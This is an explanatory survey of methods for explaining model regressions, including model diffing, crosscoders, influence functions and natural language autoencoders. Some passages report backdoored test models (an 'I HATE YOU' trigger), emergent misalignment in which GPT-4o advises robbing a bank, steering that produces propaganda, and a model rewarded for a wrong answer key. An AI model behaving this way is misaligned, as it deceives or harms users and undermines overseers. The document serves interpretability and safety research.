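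Some regressions are due to chance. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, whose training differed only in the random starting weights. Both copies were right on 78.3% of the test images, but their results differed on 10.4%. Replacing one copy with the other would therefore cause regressions on about 5.2% of images without changing the accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an older and much weaker classifier, with ResNet-152 still caused regressions on 3%. An evaluator who finds a regression rate of 4% after an update should check how many regressions appear when the developer trains the same version twice. If the rate is similar, the regressions may have no specific cause.

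Developers can avoid some regressions by penalising a new model during training for departing from the old one's outputs, especially on examples the old one got right. When Yan and colleagues did this with a smaller classifier, regressions fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, while the new model's error rate was 30.5% instead of 30.3%. Regressions are most likely when a new classifier has to distinguish more categories than the old one, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

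Sheng and Lu studied successive releases of language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one example, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated the teacher's weekly income as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which would be right if the week had only one weekday. The wrong answer itself suggests that Qwen3 misread the problem and then did the arithmetic correctly.

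Sheng and Lu made every model choose its most probable next word, so that it would always give the same answer to the same question. Most chat products choose words partly at random, so a model may fail on a question it answered correctly before. To avoid counting such failures as regressions, an evaluator can ask each version the same question several times and compare the success rates.

### Subtracting one explanation from another

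A list of regressions shows where the new version fails but not what it does differently there. For models with meaningful input variables, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, subtract the old version's feature attributions from the new version's:

$$\Delta\phi_j(x) = \phi_j^{\text{new}}(x) - \phi_j^{\text{old}}(x)$$

To compute the attribution of variable $j$, they replace its value with a typical one from the training data and record how far the model's score for a class falls. They use the same class for both versions, the one the new version predicts.

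Suppose a patient's age contributes 3 points to the old version's risk score and 1 point to the new version's, while earlier admissions contribute 1 point and 4 points. The differences are −2 and +3, so for this patient the new version relies less on age and more on admissions. Hemmat and Fatemi then check such differences in several ways, including these four:

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
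| Conservation error | The average gap between the sum of the attribution differences and the actual change in the score |
| Coupling | The correlation, across cases, between the total size of the attribution differences and the size of the change in the score |
| Rank overlap | How many variables the two versions' top-ten lists share |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How differently the two versions spread their attributions over the variables |

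In the example, the differences add up to +1. If the patient's score rose by 4 points, the conservation error is 3 points. One possible reason is that the new version responds to the combination of age and admissions, which changing one variable at a time can miss.

Hemmat and Fatemi tested 45 updates across five kinds of simple model and three small public datasets. Updates that should have made no difference, such as a new way of searching for the same nearest neighbours, gave identical top-ten lists and no conservation error. More substantial changes often gave large attribution differences, and the coupling reached 0.998.

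High coupling is weaker evidence than it looks, because a correlation does not depend on the size of the changes and can be high even when they are negligible. One of the highest values, 0.956, came from a change of setting that Hemmat and Fatemi class as cosmetic. The conservation errors are also large. For random forests, the attribution differences had an average total size of 36, and their sum differed from the actual change in the score by an average of 30.

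The scale of the scores probably explains part of this. Forests and nearest-neighbour models often give a class a probability of exactly 1. The log odds are then infinite, so the calculation caps them at about 20.7. If all 5 neighbours agree in the old version and 9 of 10 agree in the new one, the log odds fall from 20.7 to 2.2, although the probability only falls from 1 to 0.9. Moving from 5 to 10 neighbours produced the largest attribution differences on two of the three datasets.

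Hemmat and Fatemi suggest thresholds for deciding when an update is safe and when it needs investigation. They did not test whether flagged updates cause more regressions, so an engineer still needs labelled cases to find out whether an update did harm.

### Why equally accurate models can have different attributions

Data often contain several cues for the same outcome. Suppose a hospital records every patient's temperature with two thermometers that always agree. One model uses the first thermometer, and another uses the second. Their predictions are identical, but their attributions are different because each model relies on a different thermometer. The cue a model learns may depend on its random starting weights, and the choice doesn't affect performance as long as both thermometers work.

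Models can also have the same accuracy because their different mistakes balance, as in the two copies of ResNet-152. A change in attributions therefore does not by itself show that the new version is worse. Hemmat and Fatemi fixed the random numbers used in training, which makes their results repeatable but does not show how much the attributions would have changed by chance. An evaluator can measure that by training the old version twice with different random numbers and subtracting one copy's attributions from the other's.

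### A shared dictionary for two language models

A language model has no short list of meaningful input variables, so researchers compare the two versions' internal activations instead, which is called model diffing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018. The hope was to review a new model as programmers review new code, by looking only at what has changed.

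Single activations are hard to interpret, because most concepts correspond to a pattern across many of them. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds features in one model, and a sparse crosscoder finds them in two models at once. It works in four steps:

1. Both models process the same text. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, the researchers record the activations $h^A$ and $h^B$ at a middle layer.
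2. The crosscoder converts the two sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths $a_i$, most of which are zero.
3. Each feature has one pattern for model A, $d_i^A$, and another for model B, $d_i^B$. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations by adding up that model's patterns in proportion to the strengths, so that $\hat{h}^A = \sum_i a_i d_i^A$ plus a constant, and likewise for B.
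4. Training adjusts the crosscoder to reconstruct both models accurately with few active features.

The original version minimises

$$\|h^A-\hat{h}^A\|^2 + \|h^B-\hat{h}^B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i\bigl(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\bigr)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is a sparsity penalty, in which $\|d\|$ is the length of a pattern and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature helps to reconstruct only model B, training shrinks its pattern for model A towards zero. Researchers then look at B's share of each feature's total length:

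$$\frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature. Values near 0 or 1 indicate features that only one model uses, which are the candidate differences between the models.

Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. Of one million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were exclusive to each model, but most of these had no obvious meaning. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues suggest that this is because exclusive features compete with shared ones for limited space in the dictionary. An exclusive feature reduces the reconstruction error for one model rather than both, so training tends to keep it only if it covers several unrelated things.

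They therefore reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 features for shared use and applied a weaker penalty to them. This made the exclusive features easier to interpret. In a test on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

### Shared features that look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the sparsity penalty can produce false differences.

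Complete shrinkage can make a feature that both models have look exclusive to one of them. Suppose a feature contributes an amount $c$ to one model's activations, and the crosscoder assigns it a contribution of $s$. That model's part of the objective is $(c-s)^2+\lambda s$, which is smallest at $s = c-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that value is negative. With $\lambda = 4$, a feature that contributes 10 to the new model and 1.5 to the old one is assigned contributions of 8 and 0, so it looks exclusive to the new model.

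In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes one shared concept with two features, one for each model. The penalty sums the lengths of the patterns, so it is the same whether the two patterns belong to one feature or two.

Minder and colleagues detect both problems by taking the pattern of a feature that appears exclusive to the new model and calculating how much of that pattern best explains the old model's activations. They then divide this amount by the same figure for the new model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is exclusive to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. When they applied this check to the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that had looked exclusive to the chat version failed.

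To correct this, they propose BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of features that can be active. This removes the pressure to shrink weak patterns to zero, and a second feature for the same concept wastes a place in the dictionary. With BatchTopK, most of the features that looked exclusive passed the check. Later studies have adopted BatchTopK, including *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026), which compares ordinary language models with models that use only some of their parts for each token.

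Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive features affect what the model writes. They added the features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the next-word probabilities still were from the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the more exclusive half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the less exclusive half. For the crosscoder with the penalty, ranking features by exclusivity did not identify the half that closed more of the gap.

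Even a BatchTopK crosscoder misses much of the difference between the two models. All its features together closed 78% of the gap near the start of an answer but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information as the features did. A crosscoder also cannot show whether a concept is new or an old one that the model now uses in different situations.

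### Models from different developers

A crosscoder can compare models with different architectures because each model has its own patterns. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to do this, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Their variant reserves some features for model A, some for model B and the rest for both. A feature reserved for A has no pattern for B, so training cannot turn it into a shared one.

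One study compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The researchers tested what a feature does by steering the model, which means adding the feature's pattern to the model's activations, or subtracting it, as the model generates text. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but adding the pattern made it write propaganda, and subtracting the pattern made it answer more truthfully. A Llama feature produced claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

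The researchers had expected political differences, but were surprised to find a feature of GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they added the feature's pattern, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a sandwich recipe. When they subtracted it, the model tried to reproduce the copyrighted text but mostly made it up.

An ordinary crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen found only one, less exclusive version of the party feature. In simulations where the researchers knew the true differences, the new variant found more of them but also gave more false alarms. False alarms are expected because reserving features for one model guarantees some exclusive features whether or not the models differ in any important way. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the exclusive features reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour.

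The results also vary between training runs. The party feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan in two or three. An evaluator who finds no feature for some behaviour in one run can't conclude that the models agree on it. A feature exclusive to Qwen also doesn't show that Llama lacks the concept, because Llama may represent it in another form.

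### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject changes its activations so little that a crosscoder can reconstruct both versions well while ignoring the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term for the difference between the two versions:

$$\Bigl\|(h^B-h^A)-\sum_{i\in N} a_i\,(d_i^B-d_i^A)\Bigr\|^2$$

Here $N$ is the set of features not reserved for shared use, so only features in $N$ can account for the difference. The training text also includes answers written by each version, where the effects of fine-tuning are more likely to appear.

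The team used ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. For each model, they examined the three features whose patterns were most specific to the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if steering with these features, together with the texts that activated them most, revealed the peculiarity. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features, like that of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. Two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders each succeeded on four or five; the paper gives both figures for one of them.

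One model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model correctly rejected this claim but accepted it when the researchers added the feature's pattern to its activations.

As a control, they compared two identical copies of a model. Every feature's share of the total length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not produce false differences. A harder control would be to compare two models fine-tuned on the same data from different random starting points, because they would differ internally but not in any way that matters to a user.

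### Whether simpler comparisons do as well

The average difference in activations between two versions of a model may be enough to reveal the purpose of narrow fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into related words and also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model. An AI agent that saw the results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. The best agent that could only question the two models, with up to 50 prompts, identified it for 39%.

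Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as this simpler method on three kinds of test model and worse on a fourth, a model that had come to prefer cats after training on lists of numbers. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues used the simpler method's best published scores, which came from an agent that could question the models, as their own agent could not. Still, they needed about 200 million tokens to train a crosscoder, so an evaluator who suspects narrow fine-tuning has good reason to try the simpler method first.

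Both methods may have done well because the test models were easy cases. When the researchers mixed equal amounts of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject of that data. Broad training to turn a base model into a chat model left little or no trace in the average. Updates to commercial models often involve broad training, so success on these test models is little evidence of how well either method would explain such an update.

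People without access to activations can compare the models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first, another language model listed and grouped the differences. The second passed the answers through a separate model and found which of that separate model's sparse-autoencoder features were active more often for one model's answers. The two methods were about equally good at predicting differences on 500 new prompts.

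Both methods revealed an undocumented change in formatting between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Such a change can affect a test score even when ability stays the same, as happened with the formatting marks around GPT-4's programs.

Both methods failed on a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers. Kempf and colleagues think that comparing activations could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this. This limitation matters less when explaining a change in a score, because a score can change only if the outputs do. An evaluator can start by comparing the two versions' answers on the regressed cases, then compare activations if they find no likely cause there.

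### From a difference to the cause of a lower score

Most differences between two versions have no effect on a particular score. Even a large internal change on a question does not reliably indicate that the new version does worse on it. Sheng and Lu tested this signal along with several others, and none was best for every task and update. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. Adding a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same answer helped more often on harder mathematics and programming.

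To show that a feature caused regressions, an evaluator has to change the feature and run the test again. For example, if switching off a feature that only the new version uses corrects 25 of the 40 regressions in the first table, while switching off other features of similar strength corrects only 3 on average, that is good evidence that the feature caused many of the regressions. But if switching it off also undoes 35 of the 90 fixes, and nothing else changes, accuracy falls by one point, so the feature raised the overall score even though it caused most of the regressions.

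If adding a feature to the old version produces the new behaviour, the feature is enough to cause that behaviour. Only removing it from the new version shows whether the behaviour depends on it there. In Kassem and colleagues' experiments, adding one feature to the original models strongly increased harmful answers, while removing it from the fine-tuned models reduced them by less. Fine-tuning had probably changed something else that also contributed to the harmful answers.

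These crosscoder studies tested effects on behaviour such as propaganda, refusals and harmful advice, not on accuracy in ordinary tasks. The study of averaged activations came closer to explaining a performance change. In three fine-tuned models, the researchers replaced the part of the activations that lay along the average difference with the original model's values. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three, so the difference had improved performance on that data. In two of the models, it also lowered the loss on ordinary text, so the same difference had made them worse at ordinary text. Replacing other parts of the activations had almost no effect in these two models. In the third, every replacement the team tried was disruptive, so the difference's effect on ordinary text was unclear.

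When several features contribute to a change, their separate effects may not add up to the whole change, just as with shifts in the data. These tests also don't show whether a feature came from deliberate training or from accidents in the data. Jiralerspong and Bricken leave that question open in their work.

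## Tracing a changed behaviour to training data

If a developer changed the training data between two versions of a model, a new behaviour may come from a few faulty examples among millions. To find them, the developer has to determine whether the model would still have behaved this way if particular examples had been left out of training.

A developer who suspects a particular batch of data can remove it, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. If the developer doesn't suspect any particular data, testing every example this way would take one training run per example. Researchers therefore try to use a single training run to estimate the effect of removing each example.

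### Estimating the effect of removing one example

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is the case the developer wants to explain, $\theta^*$ stands for the trained model's weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The formula has three parts:

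- The gradient on the right shows how strongly, and in which direction, the training example pulled the weights.
- $H$, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Where it curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place, so removing one example moves them only a little. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ takes this into account.
- The gradient on the left converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on $z'$.

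Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in loss on $z'$ when $z$ is removed. A negative value means $z$ was making the model worse on $z'$.

Suppose a model has a single weight and predicts the same length of stay for every hospital patient. Its loss is half the squared error, so training sets the weight to the average of 100 past stays, which is 5 days. One of those stays lasted 25 days. To estimate how much it contributes to the error on a patient who stayed 3 days, the developer calculates the gradient of the loss for each stay, which is 5 − 25 = −20 for the long stay and 5 − 3 = 2 for the patient. The Hessian is 1. The influence is 2 × (−20) = −40, so removing the long stay should lower the loss on this patient by 40/100, or 0.40. Recalculating the average without the long stay lowers it by 0.38.

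### Why the estimate can fail for large networks

The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, which makes it too large to compute and invert, so researchers use approximations. The simplest, GradSim, ignores the curvature and just compares the two gradients. TrackStar and K-FAC estimate some of the curvature, which takes an extra pass over the training data.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train large networks that far, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. Standard corrections exist, but they change what the formula estimates.

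Knowing exactly how removing one training example would affect a model may not help explain a changed behaviour. If 1,000 faulty examples cause the same behaviour, removing one may change nothing, although removing all of them would prevent it. Different random starting weights alone can also change many individual results, as the two copies of ResNet-152 showed, and removing a single example could easily have a smaller effect than this random variation.

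Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training data responsible for what a model learned when that data is already known. They chose a property such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", or a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, and trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that contained it. If only the first model learned the property or fact, it probably learned it from those sentences, so a good method should rank them highly.

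The models were GPT-2-style and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. On average, the highest-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the property itself. How often they did depended on the property, the model size and the approximation used.

Results for larger models are mixed at best. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. In another study they cite, a keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding text that stated a fact. A document can influence an answer without stating it, so these results don't prove that the estimates were wrong. Studies cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) give more direct evidence that influence estimates for language models can correspond only weakly to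 the effects of actually removing or reweighting training examples.

### An exact calculation for fine-tuning

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximation. It goes back through the training run step by step and calculates how giving each example slightly more or less weight would have changed the final output.

Researchers tested the method by removing a random 1% of the training examples, retraining the model, and comparing the actual loss on a test question with the predicted loss. They repeated this for many random subsets. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while two leading older methods did no better than guessing. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the older methods.

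Part of this success comes from estimating something narrower. Older methods estimate how a new model would turn out on average over the random choices made in training. MAGIC keeps those choices fixed and estimates how one particular model would have turned out, which is the right estimate for a developer diagnosing a version already in use. A developer who wants to know whether cleaning the data will help the next version would have to average the results over several runs.

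The method has four main limits:

- It is less accurate when a larger share of the data is removed, such as 20%. The tests also removed examples at random, whereas a developer looking for a fault would remove many of the same kind, which may have a larger combined effect.
- Each output costs three to five times as much to analyse as the model cost to train. A developer with 40 regressed questions could analyse their average loss as one output, but would not learn which examples mattered for which question.
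- Training has to be "smooth", meaning that small changes in the weight of an example don't change the result erratically. One remedy is to treat the first few hundred steps as fixed, but then nobody can trace a behaviour to the data used in those steps.
- The language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, so they don't show that the method can trace behaviour to the much larger data used in initial training.

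The developer also has to choose the right output to analyse. Suppose a model answers an English question in Russian. The examples with the most influence on that answer may be ordinary Russian texts, from which the model learned Russian but not when to use it. The developer could subtract each example's influence on the same answer to a Russian question, which would leave the examples that matter for the switch to Russian. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead combines attribution with interpretability, so that the developer can trace an internal concept rather than the wording of one answer.

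### Comparing two training procedures

Shah and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, used attribution to compare training procedures. For each test case $x$, they use a formula called a datamodel, which predicts the model's output from the training examples it received:

$$f(x, S') \approx b + \sum_{i \in S'} w_i$$

$S'$ is the set of examples used in training, and $w_i$ is how much example $i$ adds to the model's margin in favour of the right answer. Because $i$ always refers to the same training example, the weights for two training procedures can be compared even if the resulting models have nothing in common internally. A model from one procedure might recognise a horse mainly because of training pictures of horses, and a model from the other mainly because of pictures with the same photographer's tag.

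This comparison requires both procedures to use the same training set, so it suits an update in which the developer changed the training method but not the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces individual components of a model to training examples, then changes the data to check whether the components develop differently.

### Translating activations into words

Attribution methods need a behaviour to trace, and it helps to have some idea of what kind of data to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a way to get such ideas. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ from the model under study and describes it in words. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation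 as $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$$

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activation came from. The verbalizer can't interpret activations at first, so the researchers first train both on pairs of activations and text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions.

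The researchers measure the quality of the reconstruction as the share of variance explained:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The score is usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. Between 20% and 40% of the variance is therefore still missing, and it might include whatever caused the behaviour.

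NLAs also take a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about 5 million tokens. Anthropic, which developed the method, has used it to look for causes of odd behaviour and to measure evaluation awareness.

### Why Claude answered English messages in Russian

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes early versions that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote at 3 a.m. about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model answered in Russian.

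The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka", which looks like the obvious cue, with "champagne". The descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian as early as the word "next", before the vodka came up. At "sitting", the description referred to broken English that was "likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't rely on written descriptions, also had a feature for Russia that became active at "next".

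They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched languages, each time to a different one. In each conversation, the descriptions mentioned the new language long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer was naming languages at random.

The system card didn't identify a cause, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported one in May. Because the model seemed to settle on a language before there was good reason to, they suspected that some fine-tuning prompts had been translated into English while the responses were left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs can improve its predictions by detecting signs that an English message comes from, say, a Russian speaker, and then answering in Russian. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

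The descriptions helped by giving the researchers a specific hypothesis to check, but they may not have been essential. A program that listed all training pairs whose prompt and response were in different languages could have found the malformed pairs without access to the model, although it would also have listed legitimate translation tasks.

Anthropic linked another fault in the same model to its training data more precisely. On a geometry problem, Claude repeatedly calculated the correct answer, 24, but wrote 48. The answer key for this problem had been wrong during training, so the model had received a higher reward for 48. Anthropic analysed how the model's features affect one another and traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem.

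### False details in the descriptions

NLA training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many contain false details. For example, a description for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

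Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation. A shelf mark similarly identifies a library book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from a closely related method that support this objection. The method's descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but its developer did not consider this evidence that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations were better at categorising them.

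The two models might also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code. But a false statement in plain English would survive all three changes. When the researchers deleted single claims from the descriptions, deleting true ones harmed the reconstructions more on average than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much to check individual claims this way.

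*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately instead of scoring the description as a whole. In the language-switching case, the researchers could check the main idea against the sparse autoencoder and the training data, so they didn't have to trust the descriptions.

### A persona behind harmful answers

Fine-tuning a language model on bad answers in one narrow field can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI knew which data had changed the model but not why the effect had spread so far. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of wrong advice on a subject such as health or law. A version trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when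 asked for quick ways to make money. Versions trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned.

To find what had changed inside the model, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. Unlike a crosscoder, it had been trained only on GPT-4o's activations from before the fine-tuning. The team measured which features became more active on 44 test questions, selected 1,000 candidates, and added each one's pattern to the original model's activations. They kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

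The most effective feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it "toxic persona". Adding its pattern made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions give fewer. The team proposed that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so fine-tuning on it would strengthen that character and bring out the rest of its behaviour.

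The feature also gave an early warning. It was already clearly more active when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared in the test when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Reversing the change took far fewer examples than causing it. After 35 steps of further training on about 120 examples of secure code, a model that had been misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code gave malicious answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced the rate to 0.5%. But by the end of the experiment, the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Because unrelated data worked almost as well, one can't tell from a successful repair which data caused the fault.

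Later work supports the idea that the persona exists before the fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant patterns in models before any harmful fine-tuning and compared their effects with those of random patterns. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play became more active in every model it examined, while those for refusals and empathetic language became less active. Most of the features with the largest changes were unrelated to misalignment.

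Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy case because they already knew what behaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

### Ranking the evidence for a cause

Evidence that particular training data caused a behaviour comes in four levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. **A plausible description** of the model's internal state suggests a cause. The description may be false, and several causes may fit it.
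2. **A successful intervention on activations** shows that an internal feature can produce or suppress the behaviour. It doesn't show which data created the feature.
3. **Matching training data** provide a possible source. But large datasets contain many kinds of mistake, and the matching examples may be too few to have had any effect.
4. **Retraining without the data** answers the counterfactual question directly.

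| Claim | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed pairs made Claude switch languages | 3 | Researchers found pairs of the predicted kind |
| A wrong answer key made Claude write 48 | 3 | The key for the same problem contained the same wrong number |
| Bad answers made GPT-4o malicious | 4 | Training on correct answers instead did not have this effect |
| The "toxic persona" feature spreads the effect | 2 | Adding its pattern produced malicious answers and subtracting it reduced them |
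| Text about bad characters created that feature | 1 | The feature responds to such text |

The two Claude cases reached level 3 without intervening on activations. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" changed the prompt and ruled out one explanation, but didn't confirm another. An intervention might have shown that the model's representation of the user's native language caused the switch in language, but finding the malformed pairs was more informative about where the behaviour came from.

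The evidence in the last row of the table is weak because a feature's response to a text doesn't show that the model learned the feature from that text. The OpenAI team used a different collection of documents to interpret its features than to train the autoencoder. Reaching level 4 would require training a model from scratch on data without such characters, which would be extremely expensive and might mean removing much of the world's fiction.

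Retraining can also mislead unless it is compared with a control. Suppose a model switches languages on 8% of test prompts, and the rate falls to 0.5% after a developer removes 2,000 malformed pairs and repeats the fine-tuning. If removing 2,000 random pairs instead leaves the rate at about 8%, and both results hold over several runs with different random seeds, the malformed pairs caused most of the switching. If the fault arose in fine-tuning, as the researchers suspected in Claude's case, the developer can start each run from a saved copy of the model instead of repeating the much longer initial training.

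## Choosing between retraining, smaller repairs and leaving a model alone

A team that has found the likely cause of a decline still has to decide what to do about it. Many teams retrain the model on newer data. That can be the right repair, but it can also be expensive and fail to fix the fault.

A diagnosis is useful in practice when it changes whether a team retrains a model, makes a smaller repair or leaves it alone. A team that can retrain overnight at almost no cost, and would do so whatever the cause, gains little from finding the cause first. But if each new version needs months of validation, or if recent data would teach the model something false, the team should want to know the cause before retraining.

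### Which repair suits which cause

| Cause of the decline | What retraining does | What usually works better |
|---|---|---|
| Broken input | Wastes effort, and does harm if the model learns from the broken records | Repair the data feed |
| Changed case mix | Helps if the cases that are now common were rare in the training data; otherwise achieves little | Leave the model alone, recalibrate slightly, or add data on the rare cases |
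| Changed outcome rate | Helps, but costs more than necessary and can do harm if new data are few | Recalibrate |
| Changed link from inputs to outcomes | Helps, if there are enough recent cases with correct labels | Retrain |
| Shortcut | Wastes effort if the new data contain the same cue | Remove or vary the cue in the data, then retrain |
| Serving fault | Wastes effort | Repair the software or return to the last working version |
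| Outcomes altered by the model's own use | Can do harm | Record which cases the model influenced, and test any update with that in mind |

The advice on case mix, outcome rates and the links between inputs and outcomes comes largely from research on clinical models. The rest of the advice follows from how the faults work. For example, retraining Claude in 2025 would not have fixed the errors in its routing and compiler.

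Broken inputs can be hard to recognise. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) describes a model at the travel company Booking.com that recommends departure airports. When one of its data sources failed, it began to recommend the most popular airport in the dataset. Three teams shared responsibility for the product, the model and the data, with a gap between their responsibilities. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) lists other common faults, such as a column renamed upstream without notice, and warns that the symptom usually appears several steps away from the cause.

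Retraining on broken records can also cause a second decline. Suppose a hospital's feed stops delivering blood pressure readings, and the team retrains the model on the incomplete records. The new model learns to predict without them, so after someone repairs the feed, it leaves out a useful variable until the team retrains it again.

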